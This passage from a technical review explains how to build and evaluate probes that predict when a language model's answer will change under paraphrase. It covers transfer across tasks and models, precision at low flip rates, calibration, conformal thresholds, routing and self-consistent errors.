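The next test is to train on some types of paraphrase and test on others. For example, an experimenter could train on synonyms and changes of sentence structure, test on questions that seek agreement, and rotate the types until each has served as the test. Hu and colleagues held out families of rewrites in this way, but their predictor had the advantage of seeing both wordings. A one-prompt forecaster sees only the original question. If users switch to rewordings that flip different questions, the labels change even though the original questions and their hidden states stay the same. A drop in AUROC could therefore mean that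 the probe has failed or that the new paraphrases expose a different weakness in the language model.

New tasks are even harder. When Cho and colleagues trained correctness probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on three other question sets, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth set, HaluEval, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47. An AUROC of 0.18 means the probe ranked most pairs of correct and incorrect answers backwards. Reversing its scores would give 0.82, but knowing to do this requires labels from the new task.

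Training on several datasets helped considerably, raising the average AUROC on unseen datasets to 0.73–0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but only to 0.50–0.56 for the GPT-2 models. A flip forecaster for several hospital departments should similarly be trained on questions from more than one of them.

Transfer between tasks is sometimes better than this. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict wrong answers from the hidden states of the question. When they fixed the layer in advance, trained the network on one of four question sets and tested it on another, most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88.

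At each stage, a paired bootstrap over whole questions shows whether the forecaster still outperforms the margin. The margin is a strong baseline here because it can't depend on the wording of a training set. When Hu and colleagues moved their original predictor to ReClor, for example, it did worse than the margin on Qwen3-32B.

Because flips are rare, the test set must be large. With a flip rate of 2.5%, 600 questions contain about 15 flips. If the AUROC is 0.82, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.13. With 4,000 questions and 100 flips, the interval is about ±0.05. The interval for the difference in AUROC between a forecaster and the margin is usually narrower, because both tend to misrank the same questions.

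### Moving a forecaster to another model

The weights of a probe trained on one model usually have no meaning in another, because the models' hidden states may differ in length or store the same information in different directions. Cho and colleagues converted hidden states from GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B to a common length, but probes trained on one model scored only 0.44 to 0.48 on the other.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing each hidden state through its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Each coordinate is

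$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(a_j) \rVert}\right),$$

where $g(x)$ joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector and $a_j$ is anchor $j$. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers, whatever its size.

Suppose the vectors for a question and an anchor in one model are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which are 53° apart. If another model stores the same information rotated by 90°, the vectors become $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, but the angle is still 53°. A probe trained on angles can therefore work in both models, unlike one trained on the original coordinates. The method needs no labels from the new model, only one run on each anchor. It will fail if the models differ by more than a rotation in ways that matter for the prediction.

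Bakker and Louizos trained probes on some models and applied them unchanged to others. The table compares the transferred probes with anchor-based probes trained on the target model. The last column shows the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that remained after transfer.

| Prediction | AUROC, same model | AUROC, transferred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU with two options | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
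| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA with two options | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |

The loss on TruthfulQA came mainly from Llama-3.2-3B, where every transferred probe was near chance although a probe trained on that model worked well. The mathematics probe also failed to transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.785 for a probe trained on that model's own hidden states. The information was present in both models, but the transferred probes did not detect it.

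Changing the prompt did less damage. Replacing the usual trivia prompt with a minimal one changed the AUROC of transferred probes by only about one percentage point. This test changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show how well the probes would work on paraphrased questions.

Transferring a flip forecaster to a new model may be harder than transferring a correctness probe. The correct answer to a question is the same for every model, but models flip on different questions. A transferred forecaster could learn which questions tend to cause flips across models and still miss those that cause flips only in the new one. The experimenter therefore needs flip labels from the new model for the final test, even if training required none. It also helps to measure the share of flips caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, because Bakker and Louizos found larger losses on this measure than on AUROC.

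### Why a good detector can raise mostly false alarms

A detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If the base rate is $\pi$, the detector catches a share $t$ of the flips, and it raises an alarm on a share $f$ of the stable cases, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The table shows the results for 1,000 questions if the detector catches 80% of flips and has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

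| Base rate | Flips | Flips caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| 8% | 80 | 64 | 92 | 41% |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

All three rows describe the same detector, with the same AUROC. The lower two base rates are close to the rates at which rewrites made Qwen3-32B fail on ReClor and MMLU, and 50% is typical of a balanced test set. A detector with 89% precision on a balanced set can therefore have 17% precision in use.

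At a base rate of 2.5%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 2% for half of its alarms to be correct. Low precision may be acceptable if responding to an alarm takes little effort. In the first row, checking the 118 flagged questions would find 20 of the 25 flips, while checking as many random questions would find about three.

### Turning scores into risks

The best threshold depends on how much compute a check takes and how serious a missed flip is. Suppose a check takes five extra runs and always reveals a flip if there is one, and a hospital would use up to 50 runs to prevent one missed flip. Checking a question with flip risk $p$ is then worthwhile when $50p > 5$, so the threshold should be 0.1.

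This calculation works only if the forecaster is calibrated, which means about 10% of the questions with a predicted risk of 0.1 flip. To test calibration, the experimenter can sort held-out questions into groups by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the actual flip rate. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low, a logistic regression with the forecaster's score as its only input can correct them.

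A change in the base rate alone requires only a shift in the log-odds, like the correction for balanced training data:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one. If the base rate falls from 8% to 2.5%, the shift is −1.22 and a risk of 0.41 becomes 0.17, which matches the change in precision in the table.

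This correction assumes that flips and stable cases receive the same scores as before, but new wordings may change those scores. Recalibration also can't repair a bad ranking, because it raises or lowers the predicted risks without changing their order. In the typo experiment, David and colleagues found that recalibration alone could not recover the lost detections.

### A threshold with a guarantee

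Conformal prediction uses held-out questions to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. For each of $n$ calibration questions, let $s_i$ be 1 minus the probability that the forecaster gave to the true label, "flip" or "stable". If the permitted error rate is $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest } s_i.$$

For a new question, the system keeps every label whose probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$. With 199 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat{q}$ is the 180th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps labels with a probability of at least 0.3. A flip risk of 0.15 leaves only "stable", and a risk of 0.85 leaves only "flip". A risk of 0.45 leaves both, so the question needs a check. At least 90% of the time, the kept labels include the true one.

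This guarantee is weak for rare flips because it holds on average over all questions. If 8% of answers flip, a system that labeled every question stable would be right 92% of the time and miss every flip.

Calibrating on flips alone solves this problem. The experimenter computes risk scores for $n$ held-out flips and sets the alarm threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. A new flip's score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most $\alpha$. With 49 flips and $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and the alarm catches a new flip with probability at least 80%.

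Finding 49 flips at a base rate of 8% would take about 600 labelled questions. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from one set of 49 flips could catch anywhere from about 68% to 90% of future flips. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, which the experimenter has to measure on stable questions.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a related method to decide when to trust a probe. Their probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict a later outcome, such as the option that Llama-3.1-8B would choose after reasoning. They chose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on validation data were correct. The system returned the predicted answer immediately if the probe's confidence was above the threshold, and otherwise let the model reason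 as usual. Across 27 classification datasets, this saved 65% of the computation on average and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

The standard conformal guarantee covers all questions rather than only the confident predictions, so it does not apply to their threshold. For predictions of whether a reply would follow a required data format, the share that were correct fell to 84% on one dataset, below the 90% target. A flip study that selects a threshold this way should measure the threshold's precision again on separate questions.

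Conformal guarantees also require exchangeability, meaning the calibration questions and the new ones could be shuffled together without changing their statistical properties. Different wordings can break this assumption. Suppose the risk scores of flips caused by synonyms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold catches 80% of these flips. If the scores of flips caused by negation follow the same distribution shifted down by 1, the same threshold catches only 44% of them.

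The remedy is to collect new calibration questions whenever the wordings change, preferably from the questions users ask. Each question should contribute only one wording, because several wordings of the same question are not independent samples. When Ashok and May trained and calibrated their probes without any data from the test dataset, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, but with data from that dataset it did not fall on average.

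### What to do with a flagged question

The most direct response is to run verified paraphrases and see whether the answer actually changes. If all the answers agree, the system can return the original one. If they differ, a majority vote would hide the disagreement, so in a clinical setting it is safer to tell the user that the answer depends on wording and send the case to a second reader.

The system can also send the question to a stronger model. Bhatnagar and colleagues built a router for questions a model is likely to answer incorrectly. Their detector runs on the question's hidden states while the model starts its reply, and takes less than 0.1% of the computation for one token. If an error is unlikely, the user receives the reply without delay. Otherwise, the system passes the question to a stronger model or another slower method, such as document search.

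Routing flagged questions to a stronger model reduces flips only if that model is more stable on them. Questions that cause flips in one model can also be difficult for others, so the experimenter should run the stronger model on paraphrases of the flagged questions and compare its flip rate with the original model's.

Abstaining is the simplest option but leaves the user without an answer. A study that uses it should report both the share of questions answered and the flip rate among them, since a system can reach a flip rate of zero by answering almost no questions. It should also report which questions the system refuses. If most of the alarms concern one finding, such as pneumothorax, the system could become useless for that finding even if its average results look good.

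### Stable answers can still be wrong

If the forecaster raises no alarm, the answer is unlikely to change, but it may still be wrong. Even a perfect forecaster would not flag a wrong answer that stays the same in every wording.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied a similar mistake, which they called a self-consistent error. A model made one when its deterministic answer to a question and 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning and were wrong. They used one wording per question, so some of these wrong answers might have changed under a paraphrase.

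Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. As a model improves, consistency checks may therefore miss a larger share of its mistakes.

Tan and colleagues compared several ways of separating errors from correct answers in four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Probes trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, which was still lower than their AUROCs on inconsistent ones.

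A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model has to process every answer, including those the flip forecaster predicts won't change, because self-consistent errors remain among them.
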